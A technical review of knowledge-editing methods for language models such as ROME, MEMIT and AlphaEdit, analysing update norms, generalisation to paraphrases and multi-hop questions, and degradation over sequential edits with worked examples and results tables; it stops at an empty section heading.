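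Exact writing becomes a problem when two facts have nearly the same key. Suppose the key (1, 1) needs a shift of 1 and the key (1, 1.1) needs none. The only update that satisfies both is (11, −10), with a norm of 14.9 and an expected disturbance of 1,189. MEMIT with λ = 1 keeps the norm at 0.29 but fails on both facts, shifting the first value by only 0.32 and the second by 0.35. Gupta and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. One of the matrices EMMET inverts was often numerically unstable, so they added 0.1 to its diagonal, which slightly relaxes the exact requirement.

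### Small outputs, not small weights

Locate-then-edit methods thus already minimize a change in outputs, but descriptions of them often don't clearly distinguish this from minimizing the change in weights. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* presents ROME and MEMIT as based on a least-squares problem with a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the weight update. *CaseEdit* (2025) writes MEMIT's objective with the same penalty and explains that small updates preserve the model's original behaviour.

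The original objective contains no such term. A Frobenius penalty would replace C in MEMIT's formula with the identity matrix, which would change the result unless ordinary keys load equally on every direction. In the example, the penalty with λ = 1 gives the update (0.33, 0.33). This update writes 67% of the residual with an expected disturbance of 1.11, while MEMIT can write the same share with an expected disturbance of 0.4.

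This matters for the claim that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. Scaling down ROME's update without changing its direction reduces the disturbance, but the model no longer fully learns the fact. Reducing the norm while still writing the full fact requires turning the update towards the minimum-norm one, which increases the disturbance.

### Spreading the change over several layers

The size of the weight change influences MEMIT's choice of layers. Meng and colleagues spread each edit evenly over a range of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), citing Zhu and colleagues' finding that smaller changes are more robust.

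MEMIT first finds the target for the hidden state at layer 8. At layer 3, it writes one sixth of the residual, which is the change still needed to reach that target, and runs the model again. It then writes one fifth of the new residual at layer 4, one quarter at layer 5, and so on until layer 8, where it aims to write all that remains. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that MEMIT has to recompute both the keys and the residual after each layer, because changing one layer alters the inputs of all later ones.

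If all six layers had equally long keys and each wrote one sixth of the residual, each minimum-norm update would be one sixth as large as a single-layer update. The combined norm of the six would be 1/√6, or about 41%, of the single-layer norm. Spreading the edit across layers can therefore reduce the total weight change while still writing the whole fact, which is not possible by shrinking a single-layer update.

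Meng and colleagues found that editing more layers improved efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli's results suggest that the benefit depends on the number of facts. MEMIT could write batches of 1,024 facts into GPT-2 XL and 4,096 into GPT-J by editing a single layer, but editing several layers worked better for larger batches. In Llama-2-7B, editing a single layer worked for up to 256 facts, and editing more layers didn't help beyond that.

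The even split also ignores errors in fitting each layer and how later attention and feed-forward blocks respond to the change, as *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) points out. One pass through the layers therefore often falls short of the target.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, measured how much each layer's portion contributes. They replaced one feed-forward block's output with the value MEMIT would try to write there, without editing any weights, and recorded how much the probability of the new answer rose. The last layer's value raised it by almost 1, but the first layer's value raised it by less than 0.1 in all three models tested. When they instead found each layer's value by running gradient descent separately for that layer, every layer's value raised the probability by almost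 1.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to spreading, since a portion of one fifth or one sixth isn't meant to change the answer on its own. Their results for complete edits are stronger evidence. Their method, BLUE, edits only the first and last layers of the range and computes a full residual for each. Adding it to MEMIT and three related methods improved performance by about 36% on average over 12 experiments that applied batches of edits in sequence, and reduced the shift in the models' internal representations. BLUE probably changes the first layer more than MEMIT does, so an even spread of small changes is not always the most robust choice.

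### What the guarantee assumes

ROME's update causes the smallest expected disturbance of any update that writes the chosen value. This is mathematically guaranteed only for a single edit to a linear layer, and only if the sample of keys is representative.

The edited matrix is linear because it only multiplies the key. This also holds in newer models with gated feed-forward blocks, which have three matrices instead of two, because editing methods change only the last one. But the layers after it are not linear. The guarantee treats two shifts of equal length as equally harmful, even if one changes the model's next word and the other has no visible effect. It also holds only for the target value that gradient descent found. Another value that produces the same answer might need a smaller residual and cause less disturbance.

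Meng and colleagues sampled the keys from Wikipedia and included every token, not only the names of subjects. The guarantee may therefore not carry over to text unlike Wikipedia, such as computer code. It is also weak for facts close to the edited one. The keys for those facts resemble k, so the edit moves their values by a large part of the residual, but there are too few of these keys to affect the average much.

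A larger sample of the same text would probably not help. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the usual sample is about 44 million keys per layer, which took 36 hours to collect for GPT-J on one GPU. C is invertible only if the sample contains at least as many independent keys as a key has entries. Samples of about that minimum size gave poor results, but in GPT-J, twice the minimum (about 32,000 keys) gave nearly the same scores as the full sample. Llama-2-7B needed about ten times the minimum. Gupta and colleagues tested single edits and batches, but not sequences of edits or the models' general abilities.

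The restriction to one edit is the most serious for robustness. ROME's formula protects ordinary keys but gives no special protection to the keys of earlier edits. Suppose that after the edit in the example, a second edit has the key (1, 2) and again a residual of 1. ROME's update is about (0.03, 0.49). Its expected disturbance is only 0.24, about a quarter of the first edit's, but it shifts the value for the first edit's key by 0.51. That value was already right, and the shift is about half the size of the original correction. Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical method for editing at scale. When they later applied it to GPT-J one fact after another, it performed well up to 10 edits and had begun to degrade by 32.

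## How edits behave on inputs they were not designed for

An edit should preserve the model's outputs on unrelated inputs but change them on related ones, including rewordings of the edit prompt, questions inside longer texts, and reasoning that uses the fact. Hsueh and colleagues describe three tests of "portability", meaning whether an edited fact carries over to what follows from it: replacing the subject's name with a synonym, asking for the relation in reverse, and asking a question that needs one further step. The continuity argument for small weight changes covers only unrelated inputs. A smaller update disturbs those outputs less, but it can also fail to change the outputs on related inputs.

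### Overlap with the edited key

The minimum-norm update for an edited key k shifts the value for another key x by the fraction k·x/‖k‖² of the residual. This fraction, the overlap, is 1 for the edited key and 0 for any key perpendicular to it. Suppose a paraphrase has an overlap of 0.8 and a neighbouring fact has an overlap of 0.5. Halving the update reduces their shifts to 0.4 and 0.25 of the residual. The paraphrase's shift is still 1.6 times the neighbour's, so scaling the update does not make it more selective.

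The size of an edit matters if a prompt switches to the new answer only above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 of the residual for both prompts. At full size, the paraphrase receives 0.8 and switches, while the neighbour receives 0.5 and doesn't, as intended. At 70% of full size, the paraphrase receives only 0.56 and fails to switch. At 130%, the neighbour receives 0.65 and wrongly switches. Any scale between 75% and 120% works, and the ratio between those limits is again 1.6. If a neighbour overlaps with the edited prompt more than the paraphrase does, no scale works for both.

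Changing the direction of the update can change the ratio of a paraphrase's overlap to a neighbour's. For ROME, the overlap between an input's key x and the edited key k is kᵀC⁻¹x/(kᵀC⁻¹k). If C = diag(9, 1), the edited key is (1, 1), the paraphrase's key is (1, 0.6) and the neighbour's key is (1, 0), the minimum-norm update gives overlaps of 0.8 for the paraphrase and 0.5 for the neighbour, while ROME gives 0.64 and 0.1. But if the neighbour's key is (0, 1), ROME raises its overlap from 0.5 to 0.9, above the paraphrase's. ROME's weighting therefore helps when neighbours share only common directions with the edited key, and hurts when they share the rare ones.

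Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, measured this fraction after ROME-style edits to LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked words anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next word. The overlap averaged about 0.6 for paraphrases and 0.03 for CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. For reverse questions, which name the object and ask for the subject, it was 0.08, and accuracy stayed at the unedited model's 22%. Writing a second key for the reverse direction raised the overlap to 0.56 and accuracy to 42%. Fitting the edit to many partly masked versions of the sentence then raised accuracy to 63%, although the overlap rose only to 0.61, so the value an edit writes matters as well as the key.

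In models that predict the next word, each token can draw only on earlier text, so the key at the end of "Chrome" is the same whether the sentence continues "was developed by", "was created by" or "was first released in". A paraphrase that changes only the words after the name therefore has an overlap of exactly 1, but so does every other question that starts the same way. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that two facts about one subject had keys with a cosine similarity close to 1 in GPT-J. When MEMIT edited both facts, the first edit succeeded much less often than when the two facts had different subjects. No choice of update size or direction in this matrix can separate Chrome's developer from its release date, so the difference has to come from the content of the value and the layers that process it.

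### What the later layers add

The layers after the edited matrix are nonlinear, so half the shift may not have half the effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) tested how models respond when the hidden state just after the first layer is moved gradually from one prompt's value to another's. The output hardly changed within large regions, then changed abruptly at their boundaries. These boundaries were sharper in larger models and after longer training. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) found that later layers could partly correct a disturbance, especially one introduced in the middle of the network.

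This is evidence for a threshold, which gives small updates an advantage because a small shift on an unrelated input may have no effect. But the threshold can also make an edit fail completely on a paraphrase when the update shrinks slightly.

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, measured how much error in the value an edit can tolerate. They added random noise to the target values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found the largest noise at which the model still reliably gave the new answer. This noise had an average length of 92.9 for single facts, but only 23.3 when one value had to encode several facts about the same subject. Rephrasing the edited sentence as a question or an instruction moved the retrieved value by 26.1 on average, more than the average noise these joint edits could tolerate.

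They attribute the movement to the C⁻¹ in the update formula, which magnifies small differences between keys in rarely used directions. Replacing C with the identity matrix reduced the movement to 17.4. Their derivation is less convincing than this measurement because it assumes that KᵀC⁻¹δ is close to zero, where K holds the edited keys and δ is the difference between two phrasings' keys. The movement they want to explain contains the same factor, so under that assumption it would also be close to zero.

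RoSE uses the identity matrix and fits each value to several phrasings. On instruction-style prompts, it raised efficacy from 75.5% to 86.7% and the paraphrase score from 52.8% to 63.8%, compared with the best earlier method. The score on unrelated facts fell by only half a point, although RoSE drops the usual protection for ordinary keys. The researchers attribute this small drop to different subjects' keys already being almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04. However, the average could be this low even if an edited subject's key were similar to those of its closest neighbours.

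Attention can also spread an edit to places where the edited key has no direct effect. If a text mentions the edited subject and then asks about something else, the model may wrongly answer with the new object. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), the distance between the hidden states before and after editing predicted this error poorly. Its correlation with the probability of the wrong answer was 0.01 for questions about a neighbouring subject and 0.31 for questions about other relations. The change in the model's attention was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 respectively.

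### Constrained fine-tuning and ROME on GPT models

Meng and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning with ROME shows the benefits and drawbacks of limiting weight changes. They applied each edit separately to a fresh copy of the model, using 7,500 CounterFact records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. Plain fine-tuning trained one feed-forward matrix on the edit prompt. The constrained version added Zhu and colleagues' limit on how much any weight could change. All scores compare the probabilities of the old and new answers.

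| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL | plain fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J | unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J | plain fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
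| GPT-J | constrained fine-tuning | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

The constraint raised the neighbourhood score by 30 points in GPT-2 XL and 68 points in GPT-J, but lowered the paraphrase score by 39 and 49 points. Efficacy hardly changed, so testing only the edit prompt would have missed the drop on paraphrases. On paraphrases in GPT-J, the new answer was on average 71 percentage points more probable than the old one after plain fine-tuning, but only 30 points more probable with the constraint.

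The two versions of fine-tuning differ in the layer they edit as well as in the constraint. Meng and colleagues chose the best layer for each method, so plain fine-tuning edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and layer 21 of GPT-J, while the constrained version edited layer 0 of both. Some of the gains and losses may be due to the layer, particularly in GPT-J.

ROME shows that an edit can protect neighbours without losing so much generalization. In GPT-J, its neighbourhood score was almost the same as that of constrained fine-tuning, but its paraphrase score was twice as high. Random openings gave ROME an advantage, but even without them its overall score in GPT-2 XL was 86.1, compared with 66.9 for constrained fine-tuning. ROME differs mainly in where and in what direction it changes the weights.

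The generated text shows similar failures. The researchers edited GPT-2 XL to state that Pierre Curie's area of work was medicine. After constrained fine-tuning, the model wrote that Curie worked with other scientists to develop vaccines, but the edit did not carry over to a prompt beginning "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", where the model wrote that he discovered radium. Plain fine-tuning carried over better to other prompts about Curie, but it also made the model describe the physicist Robert Millikan as studying the human mind.

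Constrained fine-tuning trades off paraphrase and neighbourhood scores differently in other models. When Guo and colleagues used it on two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B scored 51.9% on paraphrase and 47.3% on neighbourhood. Dream-7B scored 86.5% and 19.0%, which is more like plain fine-tuning in GPT-J. Guo and colleagues' own ROME-based editor scored higher on both measures in both models.

### Reworded names and longer contexts

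Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *Keys to Robust Edits* that edits fail on related inputs because models do not represent a subject by a stable key. They measured the similarity of a key x to the edited key k as xᵀC⁻¹k, which is ROME's overlap before normalization. In their analysis, a robust edit requires this similarity to be above a minimum for related inputs and below a maximum for unrelated ones.

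Both bounds are inversely proportional to the length of the value the edit writes. Halving that length doubles both the similarity that unrelated keys can safely have and the similarity that related keys need. This is the same limitation as in the example with 0.8 and 0.5. The derivation assumes the edited layer affects the output only through a single attention layer, so the exact bounds probably don't hold in a real model.

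To test whether real keys meet the conditions, the researchers took 100 CounterFact facts and recorded keys in LLaMA-2. They reworded each subject's name in ten ways, shuffled its tokens, or added 512 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt. With the original similarity set to 1, rewording and shuffling generally reduced it below 0.4, in some cases to the level of random keys. Adding unrelated text reduced it to between 0.2 and 0.9.

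These values differ from the cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92 that Liu, Si and colleagues found between different phrasings, but they compared the keys directly, without C⁻¹, and changed the form of the sentence around the subject's name rather than the name itself. An edit about Slovenia may therefore work well in a question about "Slovenia" and fail for "the Republic of Slovenia".

Yan and colleagues also searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated keys that resembled the edited ones. The key for "Michael Jordan" was very close to one for "Kobe" in a passage about basketball statistics, and the key for "BMW Z3" was close to one for "Toyota Celica". A search of this size finds the worst cases, so these matches are consistent with Guo and colleagues' average overlap of 0.03 for neighbours. The worst cases still matter for a widely used model because it will receive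 a huge variety of inputs.

Yan and colleagues then edited LLaMA2-7B one fact at a time and tested 400 facts. ROME succeeded on every original prompt, but on only 61.0% of prompts with a reworded subject, 89.8% of those with a long added context and 13.0% of those with a shuffled name. The result for long contexts suggests that later layers tolerate a large loss of overlap. The shuffled names are a questionable test, since the model need not treat "ia Sloven" as a name for Slovenia.

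Their remedy, REP, adds a small network that moves a subject's various keys towards the edited key, and a gate that determines which tokens the network acts on. This increases the overlap for related inputs instead of changing the size of the update. REP raised ROME's success rate on reworded subjects from 61.0% to 88.0% for rewordings used to train the network, and from 62.6% to 75.5% for new ones. The share of nearby facts that stayed intact fell from 96.1% to 94.6%.

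### Answers the model writes itself

Most of these tests compare probabilities or check a short answer, but in ordinary use the model generates text one token at a time, and an early error can lead to others. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested edits in more realistic conditions with a dataset they built called QAEdit. It has 19,249 questions with true answers, taken from three established question-answering datasets. The researchers edited the model only on questions it had answered wrongly.

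Six editing methods applied to Llama-2-7b-chat succeeded on an average of 38.5% of the questions, compared with the roughly 96% that earlier tests had suggested. GRACE and WISE, which store edits in added modules, lowered the average with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%. The other four methods averaged 52%, still far below the earlier results.

To find the causes, Yang and colleagues scored edits to Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions under different conditions. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a fine-tuning method.

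| Test condition | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, correct earlier tokens supplied, share of matching tokens | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Task instructions added to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Model generates every token itself | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another model judges the whole answer right or wrong | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Model continues until it stops by itself | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

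Scores dropped most when the model was allowed to finish its answer. It often gave the right answer first and then repeated it or added something false. For example, one model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The edit had changed the first few words without producing a sensible answer. Tests that cut the output to the length of the correct answer miss these errors.

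In realistic tests, success rates fall further after many edits. After 1,000 single edits in sequence, the average success rate across all methods and three models was 9.3%. ROME and MEMIT succeeded on at most 0.2% of the questions. FT-M averaged 40.5%, but it preserved at most about a fifth of the answers to unrelated questions in each model.

Diffusion models have similar trouble producing complete answers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that edited models often generated one token of a longer new answer but not the rest. Guo and colleagues tested edits on 2,272 QAEdit questions that Dream-7B had answered wrongly. After constrained fine-tuning, the model answered 16.2% of them fully correctly. With their best editor, it answered 23.8% fully correctly, or 20.2% when they reworded the questions.

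*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a restricted edit with a second training stage meant to make the model express the new fact in the text it generates. The first stage fine-tunes a few feed-forward layers on the question, a chain of reasoning written by the model, and the new answer. It stops raising a token's probability once that probability reaches 1.6 times its value before the edit. This cap limits changes in the outputs directly, but changes in the weights only indirectly. It doesn't bound total drift, because each new edit starts from the probabilities left by the last one.

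The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. Answers score higher when they get the facts right, follow the requested format, reason consistently and leave out unnecessary text.

The first stage alone had little visible effect. On CounterFact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the new answer for only 3.3% of edits and 1.8% of paraphrases. After the second stage, these scores were 67.1% and 53.4%, but the score on unrelated facts had fallen from 30.2% to 24.2%, and an average of general-ability tests had fallen from 54.4 to 50.3.

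Li and colleagues interpret this as the first stage storing the fact and the second teaching the model to use it. As evidence, they report that reinforcement learning raised success on zsRE from 16.6% to 62.9% after FT-M edits, but only from 2.8% to 5.2% in an unedited model. Another explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already gives sometimes. The first stage may only make the new answer common enough to be rewarded, with most of the learning happening in the second stage.

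As expected, loosening the first stage's limit improved success on edits and paraphrases but changed more unrelated answers. A limit that allowed probabilities to rise by 90% caused a particularly sharp loss on unrelated facts.

### Questions that use the fact as one step

A question may depend on an edited fact without naming its subject. Suppose an edit moves Google's headquarters to Glasgow, and a user asks where the company that developed Chrome is headquartered. The model has to identify the company as Google internally. If it does this only after the edited layer, the edited matrix never receives Google's key, so the overlap is close to zero and changing the size of the update can't solve the problem.

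*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) lists this problem, "hopping too late", among the reasons ROME fails on two-step questions. It proposes writing the same fact in several layers, so the model has more than one chance to retrieve it. This raised accuracy by 15.5 points, from about 16% to about 32%, but reduced specificity and the naturalness of the text. In this case, a larger change to the network worked better on related inputs than a minimal one.

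EtCon's second stage also helped with such questions, although Li and colleagues did not train it on them. On MQuAKE, a dataset of multi-step questions, EtCon answered 24.2% of two-step, 14.6% of three-step and 33.3% of four-step questions correctly with the new facts. FT-M answered between 2.7% and 4.2% correctly. The unedited model answered 69.1%, 36.2% and 85.4% correctly with the old facts, so even the best edits were much less useful in reasoning than the model's original facts.

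Edits can also fail when a model writes out its reasoning. *CRANE* (2026) tested edits to reasoning models that take both images and text. When the models generated freely, their reasoning could explicitly reject the edited fact because it conflicted with the image. Standard tests supply the correct tokens or check only the answer, so they don't detect this.

Two other methods from 2026 train the model on uses of the new fact. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trains on chains of reasoning and reports better results than earlier editors on paraphrases and multi-step questions. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trains on stories that give the fact a context and on questions that combine it with other facts. After this training on the MQuAKE facts, Qwen3 correctly answered 96.7% of reworded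 prompts and 82.8% of new questions that depended on the edits, and scored 87.1% on unrelated facts. The unedited model, given the correct new facts in its prompt, answered 91.2% of the new questions.

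## What accumulates when edits follow one another

The side effects and weight changes from successive edits both add up, though not necessarily at the same rate. A model can therefore fail after a thousand edits even if each one would have been harmless when applied alone to the original model.

### Interference between edits

Whether an edit with key k₁ survives depends on how far later updates shift the value for k₁. Keeping the edit small therefore protects other facts but not the edit itself. A larger edit may even last longer, because it can move the value well past the point where the model switches to the new answer.

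Shrinking every edit by the same factor doesn't solve the problem either, because it reduces what each edit writes as much as it reduces the interference.

With ROME, a later edit moves the value for k₁ by its residual multiplied by the overlap between the two keys. Suppose 1,000 later edits each have an overlap of only 0.01 with k₁, and all residuals are equally long. The total shift is about 0.32 times the length of one residual if the residuals are mutually perpendicular, but 10 times that length if they all point the same way, which would erase the first edit. An overlap too small to notice in tests of single edits can therefore matter in a long sequence.

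*Knowledge in Superposition* shows that this interference would vanish if different facts did not overlap, but it found overlap in every language model it examined. The overlaps averaged zero and had a heavy-tailed distribution, so most pairs of facts hardly interfere and a few interfere strongly. Positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, which slows the accumulation, but a single closely related edit can still do a lot of damage. The paper concludes that overlap is the fundamental reason long sequences of edits fail. Its theory establishes that this kind of interference requires overlap, but other kinds of damage may also contribute to a collapse.

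### How the sizes of updates add up

Total drift depends on how the updates' directions relate, and real updates are neither perfectly aligned nor perfectly perpendicular. If n updates each have norm a, and the average cosine between pairs of them is c, the drift is

a √(n + n(n − 1)c).

The table shows the drift for updates of norm 0.1.

| Average cosine between updates | After 100 edits | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
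|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 10.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 31.8 | 316 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

An average cosine c of 0.01 makes little difference over 100 edits, but it more than triples the drift after 1,000 and multiplies it by ten after 10,000. Drift grows with the square root of the number of edits at first, then in proportion to the number of edits once that number is well above 1/c.

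An update that writes one fact is the outer product of a residual and a second vector computed from the key. In ROME, this second vector is proportional to C⁻¹k. The cosine between two such updates is the cosine between their residuals multiplied by the cosine between their second vectors, so cosines of 0.2 and 0.05 give 0.01. An editing method can therefore reduce drift by making either the residuals or the second vectors less alike.

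### Studies of forgotten edits

Li and Chu (2024), in *Can We Continually Edit Language Models?*, called the loss of earlier edits "knowledge attenuation". They observed this loss in LLaMA2-7B and GPT-J when editing on CounterFact with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, the last of which uses a trained network to compute the weight change. They compared ten MEMIT updates and found them somewhat similar to each other. They also found that up to 80% of an update's entries were redundant. Keeping only the largest 20% and setting the rest to zero did not lower overall editing performance in tests with 100, 200 and 500 facts.

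They then wrote 1,000 facts in batches of 10, 100 or 500. Keeping only the largest entries of each update reduced forgetting somewhat but hardly changed the similarity between updates. They also tried dropping each entry at random with probability p and multiplying the remaining ones by 1/(1 − p), which kept the expected update the same. This reduced both forgetting and similarity, and worked best when they dropped 70% to 90% of the entries.

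The lower similarity does not imply that the updates interfere less, although Li and Chu interpret it that way. With p = 0.8, the multiplication makes an update's norm about 2.2 times as large. If the editor chooses the dropped entries independently for each update, the expected inner product of two updates does not change, and their cosine falls to about a fifth only because both updates are longer. The expected shift in an earlier fact's value is also unchanged, and total drift increases. If random dropping reduces forgetting, this is probably not because of reduced overlap and certainly not because of smaller weight changes.

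Their full method, AdaPLE, combines random dropping with changes to how it calculates the update. In LLaMA2-7B, its efficacy was almost the same at 1,000 and 10,000 facts (97.8% and 98.5%), but its paraphrase score fell from 96.4% to 93.6% and its neighbourhood score from 82.3% to 74.2%. Without random dropping, the paraphrase score at 10,000 facts was 89.2%.

With 10,000 facts, ROME's efficacy was 52.3%, about what a model would get by choosing randomly between the old and new answers. MEMIT's was 97.5%, close to its score when it writes that many facts in a single batch. The MEMIT test therefore probably involved far fewer weight changes than the ROME test, and may not be good evidence about long sequences of edits.

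Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, tried to measure interference directly. An earlier version of their work, *DeltaEdit* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), defines the noise for an edited fact e as

noiseₑ = ‖Σᵢ Δᵢkₑ‖² − ‖Δₑkₑ‖²,

where the sum covers every edit in the sequence. The noise is zero if no other edit affects the key kₑ. In GPT2-XL and Llama3-8B, efficacy fell as the average noise rose, and it fell sharply once the noise passed a certain level.

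This quantity is an imperfect measure of forgetting because it compares only lengths. If the other edits exactly cancel a fact's own edit, the fact is lost but its noise is negative. The sum also includes edits made before fact e. ROME writes the last fact in a sequence exactly, yet that fact can have a lot of noise because earlier edits moved its value. The relationship between noise and efficacy is therefore consistent with interference, but also with anything else that makes values longer.

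A comparison of two editing methods provides better evidence. AlphaEdit steers updates away from ordinary keys and the keys of earlier edits. Cao and colleagues found that facts activated unrelated edits much less under AlphaEdit than under MEMIT, but AlphaEdit still degraded over a long sequence. Their own method, DeltaEdit, computes the key vectors as AlphaEdit does but also constrains the residuals. When earlier edits have shifted a new fact's value by an unusually large amount, DeltaEdit makes the new residual nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones. The table gives scores after 3,000 sequential CounterFact edits. The first three columns of scores count only the model's top answer, while the last compares the probabilities of two answers.

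| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score | Neighbourhood score by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 25.7% | 16.9% | 12.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 85.9% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 92.7% |
| GPT2-XL | DeltaEdit | 93.8% | 54.4% | 53.3% | 92.9% |
| Llama3-8B | MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 81.6% |
| Llama3-8B | AlphaEdit | 77.1% | 53.9% | 17.6% | 64.4% |
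| Llama3-8B | DeltaEdit | 93.9% | 56.5% | 34.2% | 78.7% |

In Llama3-8B, constraining the residuals raised efficacy by 16.8 points, which suggests that overlapping residuals caused much of the forgetting. On zsRE, the gain was only about half a point. The researchers say this is because zsRE's answers are less alike, so the residuals overlap less even without the constraint.

Comparing probabilities can be misleading, as MEMIT's results for Llama3-8B show. The edited model's top answer was never correct, yet MEMIT had the highest neighbourhood score of the seven methods tested when that score was measured by comparing probabilities.

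### Growth of the edited matrix

Interference from later edits can explain why old edits stop working, but not why new ones fail. After a collapse, even the latest edit fails, although no later edit has interfered with it. Some researchers have therefore looked for changes in the edited matrix as a whole.

Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, applied 2,000 edits to GPT2-XL with each of four methods: ROME, MEMIT, MEND and PMET (a relative of MEMIT). The norm of the edited matrices rose with all four. The models' scores on language tasks also declined.

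Some growth in the weight norm is expected, because an update unrelated to the existing weights is nearly perpendicular to them, and adding a perpendicular matrix always increases the norm. The amount of growth still needs explaining.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, measured the norms of the edited matrices over 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B, made in batches of 100. The norms grew throughout the sequence, reaching more than ten times their original size under MEMIT and roughly double under AlphaEdit.

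These figures also put a lower limit on total drift. If a matrix's norm doubles, the matrix has moved by at least its original norm, and if the norm grows tenfold, it has moved by at least nine times that amount. So neither method made small changes overall, even though each update came from a formula that limits the effect on ordinary text.

### How edited layers can dominate the output

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues argue that growth is harmful because the final hidden state is a sum of every block's output,

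h = h₀ + Σ aᵢ + Σ mᵢ,

where h₀ is the input vector, aᵢ is the output of the attention block in layer i, and mᵢ is the output of the feed-forward block. If one vector in a sum becomes much longer than the rest, the sum points more and more in that vector's direction.

For example, suppose the edited layers and the rest of the network contribute perpendicular vectors of equal length. Their sum lies at 45° to each. If the edited layers' vector becomes ten times as long, the sum lies within 6° of that vector. The model rescales the hidden state to a standard size before making its prediction, so the other layers' contribution shrinks to about a tenth of the rescaled state's length.

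To see whether this happens, the researchers ran Llama3-8B on 30,000 examples from Wikipedia and measured the length of each block's output as a share of the total. Before editing, the feed-forward block in layer 8 accounted for about 1%. After 10,000 edits, its share was 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. Layers 4 to 8, which MEMIT edits, together accounted for 85%.

They call this effect "importance hacking". At first, a larger contribution from the edited layers helps the new facts override what the rest of the model would have produced. As the contribution keeps growing, it also overrides information that the model needs for other tasks.

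The shares are suggestive, but they measure length and ignore direction, so long vectors that partly cancel still count in full. An edited layer's share can also rise because other layers contribute less. Gupta, Fang and colleagues found signs of this in GPT2-XL after 2,000 ROME edits. The hidden state was as long as in the original model up to layer 17, the edited layer, but only about half as long by layer 40. If longer outputs from the edited layer were the only change, one would generally expect longer hidden states.

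The hidden states also changed direction. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell which of two layers a hidden state came from, and these were almost always right for the unedited model. After 2,000 edits, they often misclassified states from layers after the edited one. The later layers were therefore receiving inputs quite unlike those in training. This could explain why new edits fail after a collapse, since an edit works only if the later layers turn its value into the right answer.

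### How one edit changes the norm

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* derives an exact formula for the effect of a single edit on the norm. For any update Δ,

‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + ‖Δ‖² + 2⟨W, Δ⟩,

where ⟨W, Δ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Let v = Wk be the old value, v′ the new one and r = v′ − v the residual. For the minimum-norm update rkᵀ/‖k‖², the last two terms are

‖Δ‖² = ‖r‖²/‖k‖² and 2⟨W, Δ⟩ = 2 r·v/‖k‖².

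Because ‖v′‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖r‖² + 2 r·v, these add up to the difference between the squared lengths of the new and old values, divided by the squared length of the key:

‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v′‖² − ‖v‖²)/‖k‖².

The norm therefore grows only if the new value is longer than the old one. Suppose the key has length 2, the old value length 3 and the new value length 5. The squared norm then rises by (25 − 9)/4 = 4, whatever the directions of the two values. But the size of the update is 1 if the values point in the same direction and 4 if they point in opposite directions. If the new value has the same length as the old one, the edit may need a large update and still leave the norm of the matrix unchanged.

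For ROME, the same formula holds if kᵀC⁻¹k replaces ‖k‖² and ‖WC^½‖² replaces ‖W‖². This weighted norm is the average squared length of the matrix's outputs on ordinary text. Writing values longer than the old ones therefore makes the edited layer's outputs longer on average for all text, as Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues observed in Llama3-8B.

### The feedback between weights and values

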